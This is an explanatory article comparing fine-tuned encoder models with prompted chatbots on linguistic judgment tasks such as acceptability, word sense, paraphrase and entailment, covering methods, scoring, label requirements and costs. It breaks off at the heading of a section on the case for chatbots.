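# In-context learning versus fine-tuning for language understanding: prompted chatbots and fine-tuned encoders on linguistic judgment tasks

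## How a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted chatbot each judge a sentence

Fine-tuning and in-context learning are two ways of making a language model do a particular task. A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for stretches of text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, an initial round of training on large amounts of text without task labels. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, which changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user writes an instruction in the prompt, often with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text.

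In linguistic judgment tasks, a model decides whether a sentence sounds well formed to a native speaker, whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, whether two sentences are paraphrases, or whether one sentence follows from another. Engineers use these tasks to compare models, and linguists use them to study how much grammar a network can pick up from text. Until about 2020, the usual method was to fine-tune a fairly small model for each task. Now anyone can ask a chatbot instead, and researchers disagree about whether that works as well.

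### Encoders and decoders

Both methods start from a pretrained Transformer, a network that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector using information from the vectors of other tokens. Encoders and decoders differ in which other tokens they use.

An encoder represents each token using the whole sentence, including the words on both sides of it. The best-known encoder is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in its training text at random and trained the network to recover them from the rest of the passage. They could not train it to predict the next word, because a network that uses both directions would already have that word in its input. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder. They either replaced the others with a random word or left them unchanged, so that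 the network would not come to depend on a placeholder that never appears in ordinary text. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and the model has two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million weights.

In a decoder, each token draws only on the tokens to its left. The model therefore has to predict the next word without access to it, and decoders are trained on this task. They generate text by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a decoder with 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT. Chatbots are decoders trained further to follow instructions, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards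 answers that people rate highly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this further training is a large part of why a system like ChatGPT can answer a plain question without careful prompt design or a string of examples.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

The sentence "Usually, any lion is majestic" is labeled "unacceptable" in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) compiled in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* from example sentences in linguistics books and articles. This one comes from a 1998 paper by Veneeta Dayal.

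The sentence uses "any" in a subtly wrong way, though its verbs agree with their subjects and its meaning is easy to guess. English allows "You can take any card" but not "John took any of the cards" or "John must take any of the cards", and linguists have argued for decades about what the restriction is. *On universal Free Choice items* (Menéndez-Benito, 2010) reviews the proposals. An older one treated this "any" as a relative of "a", which can also make a general claim about a whole kind ("a lion is majestic"). Dayal argued that the two words behave differently, and the lion sentence being judged fits her argument, because it stops sounding odd when "a" replaces "any". A person or model judging the sentence therefore has to be sensitive to a restriction that few speakers could state.

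To fine-tune BERT on CoLA, a researcher first splits the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A special token, CLS (for "classification"), goes in front of every input. CLS doesn't stand for a word, but its vector can collect information from all the other tokens as the sentence passes through the layers (12 of them in the smaller BERT). The output at that position is a vector *C* of 768 numbers, which represents the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues note that *C* is not a meaningful sentence summary before fine-tuning, since pretraining has shaped it only for the side task about consecutive passages.

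On top of *C* the researcher adds a classification layer, a table of weights *W* with one row for each label. With two labels that makes 2 × 768 = 1,536 new numbers, next to the 110 million already there. Multiplying *C* by each row gives a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(\text{unacceptable}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_a}}$$

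where $z_u$ and $z_a$ are the scores for "unacceptable" and "acceptable". Suppose that early in training the lion sentence gets 0.0 for "unacceptable" and 0.4 for "acceptable". The probabilities are then about 0.40 and 0.60, and the model is leaning the wrong way.

The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, here −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. If the model had given "unacceptable" a probability of 0.90, the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6, so the loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. For every weight in the network, the training program calculates how a small change would affect the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning in this sense adjusts all of BERT's original weights as well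 as the new layer.

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in batches of 32 examples, going through the training data three times. CoLA has 8,551 training sentences, so this takes roughly 800 small updates and at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Training the larger BERT on small datasets sometimes went badly, so they ran it several times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on a separate development set.

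After fine-tuning, the weights stay fixed. The model takes a new sentence and outputs a probability for each of the two labels, and the label with the higher probability is its judgment. The lion sentence is in CoLA's training set, so a model fine-tuned on CoLA will have been trained on it three times, with its label. A fair test uses sentences that the model was not trained on.

The fine-tuned model can only choose between its two labels; it cannot decline or answer a related question. It also receives no definition of "acceptable". The labels are just numbers, and whatever meaning they have for the model comes from the 8,551 training examples.

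Probing is halfway between fine-tuning and prompting. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations and leave the model unchanged. They use probes to find out what information the model already contains, since training can improve only the classifier.

### In-context learning, step by step

For a chatbot the same job starts with writing. A prompt for the lion sentence, with three labelled sentences from CoLA as examples, might run:

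> Decide whether each sentence is acceptable English. Answer Yes or No. *They can sing.* → Yes. *Many evidence was provided.* → No. *The gardener planted roses in the garden.* → Yes. *Usually, any lion is majestic.* →

The prompt has an instruction, any examples with their answers, and a test sentence whose answer is missing. Brown and colleagues called a prompt zero-shot if it had no examples, one-shot if it had one, and few-shot if it had several. For GPT-3, "several" usually meant 10 to 100, because no more would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. They drew the examples at random from the task's training set. If the task had a development set, they first tried a few different numbers of examples on it.

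The decoder processes the prompt from left to right. At the last position, after the final arrow, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The pattern in the prompt makes "Yes" and "No" likely. The weights do not change, so the model keeps nothing from the examples if the user deletes the prompt.

How a chatbot uses the examples in its prompt is less clear than how fine-tuning uses them, since in fine-tuning each example contributes to a definite change in the weights. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes it as a form of pattern completion. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

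There are two ways to get a verdict from the chatbot. The more obvious is to have it write an answer and then read the text. An answer that begins with "No" counts as a judgment that the sentence is unacceptable. Most people use chatbots this way, and it requires only a chat window. It also allows chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. The drawback is that a free-form answer may not clearly fit a label. If the chatbot replies that the sentence is understandable but a little unusual, somebody has to decide which label applies.

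Another method compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" and takes the larger as the verdict. If "Yes" gets 0.45, "No" gets 0.30, and other tokens share the remaining 0.25, the verdict is "Yes". This method always gives a verdict, even when the model would have written something else. Brown and colleagues used a similar method for two-way tasks, giving the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. When the options were longer than one token, they usually compared the average probability per token, because longer strings tend to have lower total probability.

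A model may favour "Yes" simply because "Yes" often follows a question. On three of their multiple-choice datasets, Brown and colleagues corrected for such habits by dividing each option's probability by its probability after "Answer:" with no question. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.50 and "No" 0.20 without the question, the ratios for the lion sentence would be 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for "No", and the verdict would change from "Yes" to "No". The figures are made up, but they show that a prompted judgment depends on the model, the prompt and the rule for reading the output. A fine-tuned classifier has a built-in rule for reading its output, and training has fitted its weights to that rule.

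Decoders can be fine-tuned too, though fine-tuning and encoders usually go together. The first GPT was a decoder, and its developers fine-tuned it for each task much as Devlin and colleagues did with BERT. Brown and colleagues could also have fine-tuned GPT-3, but they left that for future work because they were interested in what a model can do without task-specific training.

### The tasks and the test collections

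The table lists the seven test sets that come up most often in the debate, with the number of labelled examples available for fine-tuning. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of tasks with a shared leaderboard.

| Test set | Collection | The judgment | Labelled training examples | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GLUE | Is this sentence acceptable? | 8,551 | MCC |
| BLiMP | neither | Which of these two sentences is acceptable? | none | accuracy |
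| WiC | SuperGLUE | Does this word have the same sense in both sentences? | 5,428 | accuracy |
| MRPC | GLUE | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | about 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | GLUE | Do these two questions mean the same? | about 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | GLUE | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | about 393,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | both | Does the second text follow from the first? | about 2,500 | accuracy |

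CoLA has 10,657 sentences from 23 publications, including syntax textbooks, a reference work on English verbs and a dissertation on questions. Its labels are the judgments the linguists printed, and native speakers usually but not always agree with them. Warstadt and colleagues left out some kinds of bad sentence, such as those that only break a school grammar rule, like the one against ending a sentence with a preposition, and those that are odd only because they conflict with facts about the world. They also kept six of the publications out of the training data. Test sentences from those six are called out-of-domain, and test sentences from the other 17 are called in-domain. A model that does well on in-domain sentences and badly on out-of-domain ones has probably adapted to particular authors and the constructions they favour. GLUE reports a single score for both groups.

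*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests language models on minimal pairs instead of single sentences. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The dataset has 67 sets of 1,000 generated pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher string probability, which is the probability of the sentence as a whole, so it needs no further training and no prompt. The comparison works because the two sentences are alike in length and nearly alike in wording, the main other things that affect a string's probability. CoLA sentences are not paired, and there is no agreed way to turn a single sentence's probability into a yes or a no, so CoLA has traditionally needed a trained classifier. Warstadt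 and colleagues point out that a good CoLA score may therefore reflect what the model learned in pretraining or what it learned from the CoLA examples, and the score alone cannot separate the two.

WiC (Word-in-Context) tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) took pairs of example sentences from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, three dictionary-like resources, and counted a pair as "true" if the resource lists both sentences under the same sense of the target word. For example, the bed of a river and the bed one sleeps in make a false pair, while a two-hour window of clear weather and an expanded window for catching thieves make a true one. Dictionaries can split senses very finely (WordNet has more than 40 for the verb "run"), so they removed pairs whose senses were closely related. They also included equal numbers of true and false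 pairs, so guessing scores 50%. The model never sees the list of senses, so, as *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out, it must determine how finely to divide a word's meanings, and its score depends on whether its divisions match those of the human annotators.

Two of the sets concern paraphrase. MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, contains 5,801 pairs of sentences from news reports. Dolan and Brockett (2005) extracted the pairs with a program and had people label them, as they describe in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*. QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, is much larger and consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora. Paraphrases make up 68% of the pairs in MRPC and 37% in QQP.

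One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To build MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, showed crowdworkers a sentence and had them write one that was definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. For the test items, four more people labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes became the gold label, the answer counted as correct. The first sentences come from ten genres, from telephone calls to travel guides, and only five of the ten appear in the training data, so MNLI too has an in-domain and an out-of-domain half. RTE is a smaller set from a series of annual competitions and has only two labels. In one item, the text reports the death of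 Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the second sentence says that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is "false" because the text does not establish that he had an accident, although he did.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine such tasks, all from existing datasets, and averaged a system's scores into one number. Some of the tasks deliberately have little training data, to favour models that already have general knowledge of language. By July 2019 the best systems had passed the benchmark's estimate of human performance. In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks that kept RTE and added WiC. Both benchmarks date from before chatbots, when systems were nearly always trained on the examples provided.

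### Scoring a lopsided test

About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable. A judge that answers "acceptable" every time, without reading anything, is therefore right 70% of the time, which makes accuracy a poor measure. CoLA's standard score is instead the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It starts from four counts. Taking "acceptable" as the positive label, TP (true positives) is the number of acceptable sentences that the judge accepts and FN (false negatives) the number it rejects; TN (true negatives) is the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects and FP (false positives) the number it accepts. Then

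$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The score is the correlation between the judge's answers and the labels. It ranges from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (every answer right). The figures here are the correlation times 100.

On a test with 70 acceptable and 30 unacceptable sentences, a judge that correctly labels 65 of the acceptable ones and 20 of the unacceptable ones has an accuracy of 85%. The four counts are TP = 65, FN = 5, TN = 20 and FP = 10. The MCC's numerator is 65 × 20 − 10 × 5 = 1,250, and its denominator is the square root of 75 × 70 × 30 × 25, or about 1,984. Dividing gives 0.63, which is reported as an MCC of 63 after multiplying by 100.

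The judge that always answers "acceptable" has TP = 70 and FP = 30, and its other two counts are zero. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both zero, so the coefficient is undefined. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) replaces the zero counts with a tiny number, and the coefficient approaches 0 as that number shrinks. By this convention, the judge has 70% accuracy and an MCC of 0. Its F1, the score that GLUE uses alongside accuracy for paraphrase, would be 82, which is higher than its accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's positive answers that are right (70% here) and the share of positive cases that it finds (100%).

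Less extreme cases show the same thing. A lenient judge that accepts 68 of the 70 good sentences but catches only 4 of the 30 bad ones has an accuracy of 72% and an MCC of about 20. Such a judge would probably wrongly accept the lion sentence, and most of the difficulty in CoLA comes from sentences like it.

Researchers disagree about how the two methods compare on these tests, and there are three main views. The first is that fine-tuned encoders are still better at these judgments when there are labelled examples to train them on. The second is that prompted chatbots have caught up, and need only a handful of examples or none. The third is that most comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because they test a small fine-tuned encoder against a far larger prompted decoder.

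## The case for fine-tuned encoders

The case for fine-tuned encoders is mainly practical. A linguist with a few hundred labelled sentences and one ordinary graphics card can train a model that classifies new sentences about as well as a far larger prompted chatbot. It costs a few dollars per million sentences to run. She keeps the weights on her disk, so the model will give the same results next year as today.

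### BERT's first results

The argument goes back to 2018, when the larger BERT model scored an MCC of 60.5 on CoLA's test sentences. The first GPT had scored 45.4, and earlier systems about 35. Devlin and colleagues reported gains on every GLUE task they tried. Accuracy rose from 61.7% for the best earlier system to 70.1% on RTE, despite its small training set, and from 82.1% to 86.7% on MNLI.

They made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT so that they could compare the two. The architectures were nearly identical, except that GPT was a decoder. The smaller BERT scored 52.1 on CoLA, almost 7 points above GPT, and Devlin and colleagues credited the use of context on both sides. (BERT's training text was also larger.)

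Every system in that comparison learned from the full set of labels, and none was prompted. The 2018 results explain why encoders became the default tool for language judgments, but they don't show how an encoder compares with a chatbot or how few labels would be enough.

### How many labels an encoder needs

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained encoders on growing portions of eight English datasets, starting from one example per class. They wanted to find how many labelled examples a fine-tuned small model needs to beat a prompted large one.

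Four of the datasets have two labels. CoLA tests acceptability, MRPC tests paraphrase, SST-2 tests whether a short text is positive or negative, and BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage. The other four have between 4 and 14 labels, which are news topics in AG News, question types in TREC, requests to a voice assistant in SNIPS, and kinds of encyclopedia entry in DBPedia.

The encoders were the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same design but more training text. The prompted models were GPT-4o mini, LLaMA-3 8B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and the much smaller Flan-T5. The score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The judge that always answers "acceptable" has an F1 of 82 but a macro-F1 of 41.

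An encoder trained on only 50 labelled sentences may do well or badly depending on which 50 they are, and the performance of a few-shot prompt also depends on its examples. Pecher and colleagues therefore ran every fine-tuning setting 100 times and the prompted settings 20 times (10 for GPT-4o mini, to save money). Each run used a new random split of the data, a new choice of labelled examples and a new starting point for training.

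This gave them an average score $\bar F$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each method at each number of labels $n$, and they used these to define two break-even points. The average break-even point is the smallest $n$ at which the encoder's average score is higher:

$$\bar F_{\text{tuned}}(n) > \bar F_{\text{prompted}}(n)$$

The cautious break-even point allows for variance. It is the smallest $n$ at which a poor run of the encoder still beats a good run of the prompted model, where "poor" and "good" mean one standard deviation below and above the average:

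$$\bar F_{\text{tuned}}(n) - s_{\text{tuned}}(n) > \bar F_{\text{prompted}}(n) + s_{\text{prompted}}(n)$$

Suppose that a zero-shot prompt scores 70 on average with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder that averages 71 with 300 labels has passed the average break-even point. If its standard deviation is 4, though, a poor run scores 67 and a good run of the prompted model scores 71, so it hasn't reached the cautious one. With 700 labels it might average 74 with a standard deviation of 2, and then it has, by 72 to 71. Now suppose that a few-shot prompt averages 72 but varies by 6 depending on its examples. A good run scores 78, and an encoder that levels off at 78 will never reach the cautious point, although it is better on average by a wide margin. (These scores are invented.)

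The table compares the best encoder with the best prompted model on each dataset. Each cell lists the average break-even point first, then the cautious one.

| Dataset | Number of labels to choose from | Examples needed to beat zero-shot prompting | Examples needed to beat few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
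| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never |
| AG News | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
| TREC | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| SNIPS | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never |
| DBPedia | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |

On CoLA, an encoder needs about 350 labelled sentences to beat a chatbot that has only an instruction, or 700 to beat it reliably. It needs about 500 to beat a chatbot that also has examples. The "never" means that the encoder did not clearly beat a good few-shot run even with all the training data, which was 60% of the labelled sentences. Most of that uncertainty comes from variation in the chatbot's results. Pecher and colleagues found that an encoder's results hardly vary once it is trained on most of a dataset, while few-shot prompting varied more than any other method, largely because the examples were chosen at random. A user who happens to choose good examples may match the encoder on CoLA,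 but cannot tell without labelled sentences to test on.

The paper's title puts break-even at 100 labels, but the plain average of the eight zero-shot break-even points in this table is 680, most of it due to BoolQ. The figure of 100 pools results from all the models, including prompted models that did badly, and from two quite different groups of tasks. On the four many-class datasets, an encoder needs 30 to 40 labels to beat a zero-shot prompt. On three of the two-class datasets it needs 350, and on BoolQ it needs thousands, because answering a question about a passage takes more language understanding than these small encoders have. Even with the full BoolQ dataset, BERT failed to beat most of the other approaches. Acceptability, word sense, paraphrase and entailment judgments mostly have two or three classes, so 350 to 500 labels is a better guide for them than 100, and some will need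 many more.

In *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, Wang, Qu and Ye (2024) found the same difference between tasks when they tested GPT-4o, a stronger model than any Pecher and colleagues prompted. On news items about the economy, with two labels, the larger RoBERTa reached 73.9% accuracy after training on 1,000 examples, and GPT-4o reached 73.8% with two examples per label. On New Zealand parliamentary speeches, with eight labels, RoBERTa reached 49.0% with 200 examples and 61.7% with 1,000, while GPT-4o stayed at about 41% regardless of how many examples its prompt contained.

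Some choices in the break-even study probably favoured the encoders. Pecher and colleagues tuned one prompt format on Mistral-7B and used it for all the models. The CoLA version was a single line asking for the grammatical acceptability of the sentence, with "No" and "Yes" as the options. The models could write at most 10 tokens, which rules out chain-of-thought prompting. Contamination would favour the chatbots, since a chatbot whose pretraining data included CoLA's labels would look better than it is, and Pecher and colleagues could not check for this.

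Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the prompted models, using instructions as well as labels. These models did nearly as well with 10 labelled examples as with thousands, and an encoder needed 1,800 labels to overtake them on CoLA. Pecher and colleagues recommend this method to anyone with enough computing power. Their results therefore support training on labels more strongly than they support choosing an encoder, whose remaining advantage is that it needs less computing power.

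### Cost, speed and repeatability

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the price, speed and accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) with those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and the longer film reviews of IMDB, and two topic datasets, AG News and DBPedia. None involves grammar. The encoders learned from the full training sets, between 25,000 and 560,000 examples, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would do with a few hundred. The price and speed results apply better to small training sets, because the number of training examples doesn't affect how long a trained encoder takes to judge a sentence.

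| Model | IMDB, macro-F1 | AG News, macro-F1 | SST-2, macro-F1 | SST-2, median time per request | SST-2, cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 147 ms | $7.79 |
| DistilBERT | 92.7 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 98 ms | $5.19 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 133 ms | $7.07 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 96.1 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 377 ms | $192.48 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 96.2 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 326 ms | $387.48 |
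| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 96.5 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 1,394 ms | $326.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 96.5 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 1,109 ms | $599.67 |

Which approach is more accurate depends on the dataset. The chatbots lead by almost two points on IMDB, and the encoders lead by about three on AG News. BERT and few-shot Claude are level on SST-2. On DBPedia, the best encoder scored 99.4 and the best chatbot scored 98.8.

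The costs are much further apart. The encoders ran on a rented server with two processor cores and no graphics card, at $53 per million seconds. BERT takes 0.147 seconds per request, so a million requests cost $7.79. A chatbot's provider charges by the token. An SST-2 request to GPT-4o averages 73 input tokens, at $2.50 per million, and one output token, at $10 per million, so a million requests cost about $192. Examples in the prompt raise the cost because the user pays for them again with every request. Few-shot prompting roughly doubled the cost for both chatbots on SST-2, and a prompt with hundreds of examples would multiply it many times over. All prices are from 22 January 2026.

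Fine-tuned encoders also give more repeatable results. Valdes Gonzalez ran every chatbot setting three times with identical prompts at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. The scores still varied slightly. Zero-shot GPT-4o on AG News had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. RoBERTa's was 0.14 across three separately trained copies, and a single trained copy has no such variation. The larger worry is that a provider may update or withdraw a model, after which nobody can reproduce the old labels, whereas a linguist can publish an encoder's weights with her paper.

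An encoder's owner can also check its probabilities against held-out sentences and adjust them, whereas many chatbot services return only text, or scores that aren't comparable from one version to the next. Adjustable probabilities are an advantage in judging acceptability, since a linguist may be most interested in the sentences with a probability near 50%.

### Tasks with specialist labels

Prompting has trailed fine-tuning most on tasks whose labels come from a linguistic theory. One such task is identifying argument structure constructions, clause patterns that linguists treat as having meanings of their own. "She ran to the mountains" and "she ran in the mountains" have the same grammatical structure on the surface, but the first is an intransitive motion construction because "to the mountains" is the goal of the movement. The second is a simple intransitive because "in the mountains"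 only gives the location.

*Leveraging pre-trained language models for linguistic analysis* (Sung and Kyle, 2024) compared RoBERTa, fine-tuned on hand-annotated sentences, with prompted GPT-4 at labeling seven constructions. On 282 test sentences, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.43 with no examples in the prompt to 0.56 with 3 and 0.63 with 10. RoBERTa reached 0.89, and still reached 0.81 when trained on only 469 sentences. This is probably the best single result for the claim that a few hundred labels are enough, although GPT-4 is now an old model. The 10-example prompts cost $29.56, or about 10 cents per sentence.

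Fine-tuning also beat prompting in a newer study of constructions, though the fine-tuned model was a decoder. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Lora Fine-Tuning and Knowledge Bases for Construction Identification*, had models decide whether a sentence contains the ditransitive construction, as in "She gave him a book". Qwen3-8B reached 93.6% accuracy after fine-tuning and beat Qwen3-MAX, which they only prompted. They also tried a system that looked up passages of linguistic theory before answering, but it did poorly, so theory was apparently no substitute for labelled examples.

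Researchers have tested discourse relations more often. A discourse relation is the link between two neighbouring stretches of text, such as cause or contrast, and it is implicit if no word like "therefore" marks it. "Mary lost her keys. She could not enter her office" has an implicit causal relation. The Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper articles, has 36 types of relation in a three-level hierarchy. Some are hard to tell apart, such as giving an instance of something and giving more detail about it, or contrast and concession.

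*Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung, Ahmad et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 in December 2023, giving it a choice of 14 of these relations, each with a typical connecting word as a hint. GPT-4 was right 36.8% of the time, against 67.8% for the best trained model. The paper also tested ways of dividing the task into smaller questions. Asking about each relation in turn, with a definition and two examples, lowered accuracy to 30.7%. Asking questions that avoided the relation's name (for instance, which of the two sentences describes the earlier event) gave 37.0%. Having GPT-4 insert a connecting word first, a method that works with untrained human annotators, gave 15.5%.

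Later chatbots have done better, but trained models have stayed ahead. *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (Costa and Kosseim, August 2025) reported that fine-tuned encoders consistently beat few-shot GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick on implicit relations in every language setting tested. *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, November 2025) tested chatbots that reason before answering. On 38 discourse datasets, which include both explicit and implicit relations, these chatbots trailed trained models by about 20 points on average. On the Penn-style datasets, GPT-5-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 47.4%, while five trained systems, each with fewer than 4 billion weights, scored between 70.6% and 79.0%.

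The most recent and most demanding comparison is *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, October 2026), in which models divided whole documents into clauses and built a labelled tree of the relations among them. On a standard set of newspaper articles, a fine-tuned encoder with 400 million weights scored 52.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights and annotated examples in its prompt, scored 28.2. Formatting errors explain part of the gap, since 9 of DeepSeek's 38 trees were malformed and counted as zero. They can't explain all of it, because two prompted Qwen models scored 24.0 and 17.5 even with software that made malformed trees impossible. The best score, 55.1, came from a fine-tuned decoder with 31 billion weights, but fine-tuned decoders of the encoder's size did much worse than the encoder.

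Specialist labels probably favour training because the annotators followed a manual with rules for hundreds of borderline cases. A chatbot can apply the general concept of contrast, but a model can learn these specific rules more easily from thousands of examples than from a short description. Even experts who know the manual often disagree. Yung and colleagues cite two studies of implicit relations in which chance-corrected agreement between experts was only 0.47 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. A chatbot's "wrong" answer may therefore sometimes be a reasonable reading that the annotators decided against.

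### Stronger chatbots

One objection is that encoders have mostly beaten weak chatbots. Those in the break-even study were small or cheap even by 2024 standards. A better chatbot raises the score the encoder has to beat, so the break-even point rises or disappears.

Pecher and colleagues partly answer this objection, because bigger prompted models were not consistently better in their study. On AG News, RoBERTa needed 300 labelled examples to overtake few-shot Flan-T5, the smallest of the prompted models, but only 50 to overtake the LLaMA and GPT models. On the two-class datasets, however, the largest models took the most labelled examples to beat. Most grammatical judgments are two-class tasks, so the objection holds for them even within the study.

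The claim that a few hundred labels are enough is even weaker for sentiment. In Valdes Gonzalez's figures, few-shot Claude Sonnet 4.5 matches a BERT fine-tuned on 47,144 labelled SST-2 examples, and a BERT fine-tuned on 500 would almost certainly do worse than Claude. The claim is out of date for tasks that chatbots already do this well.

The objection has less force for specialist labels, where trained models have kept their lead over recent chatbots. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, October 2026) describes a system that the tutoring company Preply uses to track what its English learners have mastered. For each thing a learner says, a model has to find which of 34 grammar concepts the learner attempted, mark the exact words, and decide whether the usage was correct. On a test set that mirrors ordinary lessons, a fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion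 weights found 85% of the annotations with all three parts right. The prompted models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 found 76% and 63%. The small model was also more precise, and it cost about one-sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4, partly because its prompt had 375 tokens, whereas GPT-5.4 needed 3,810 to explain the concepts and the marking rules.

This is good evidence for fine-tuning but weaker evidence for the original view, because the small model is a decoder and learned from about 187,000 examples, most of whose labels GPT-5.4 had written or revised. The chatbots are also catching up. The fine-tuned model led GPT-5.4 by 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 9, and the strongest chatbots on sale at the end of 2026 are newer than either.

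Prompting can also do better than the lowest published scores suggest. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5's score for recognising acknowledgements in conversation rose from about 0.55 with no examples to 0.78 with four. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (November 2026), Tichý, Marklová and colleagues tested 48 models on nine annotation tasks, from word forms to discourse. They reported high agreement with the reference labels on several tasks, including some on historical English, and they advise testing models on the task at hand instead of trusting a general ranking. A trained encoder might still do as well or better where agreement is high, but on some tasks it would have little left to gain.

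### What 500 labels and a million sentences cost

A linguist with 500 labelled sentences might want acceptability judgments on a million more. The SST-2 prices are a fair guide to the cost, because CoLA-style sentences are short.

Training BERT costs about 12 cents. Ten passes through 500 sentences make 5,000 training steps of one sentence each, and each step takes roughly three times the computation of a judgment, so the total is equivalent to 15,000 judgments at BERT's rate. Judging the million sentences then costs $7.79 and takes 41 hours on one small server, or less on several. The same job costs $192 with zero-shot GPT-4o and $600 with few-shot Claude Sonnet 4.5.

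If she still has to write the labels, 500 of them take a little over four hours at two sentences a minute. At $20 an hour, they cost $83 and bring the encoder's total to about $91, which is still the cheapest option for a million sentences. For 10,000 sentences, though, zero-shot GPT-4o is far cheaper, at about $2. On these assumptions, the encoder becomes cheaper than zero-shot GPT-4o at about 450,000 sentences. The true figure is lower, because a careful chatbot user also needs some labelled sentences to check its answers.

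She needs to test the encoder too. If she sets aside 100 of her 500 sentences for this, 400 remain for training. Going by the CoLA results, that is enough to beat a zero-shot prompt on average but not a few-shot one. With only 100 test sentences, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so she may not be able to tell which method is better on her own data.

For a single corpus, the encoder saves a researcher a few hundred dollars at most, and she may care more about being able to repeat the work. If she collects another million sentences next year, the encoder will judge them for another $8, and any change in the proportion it accepts will come from the sentences, not from an update to the model.

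## The case for prompted chatbots

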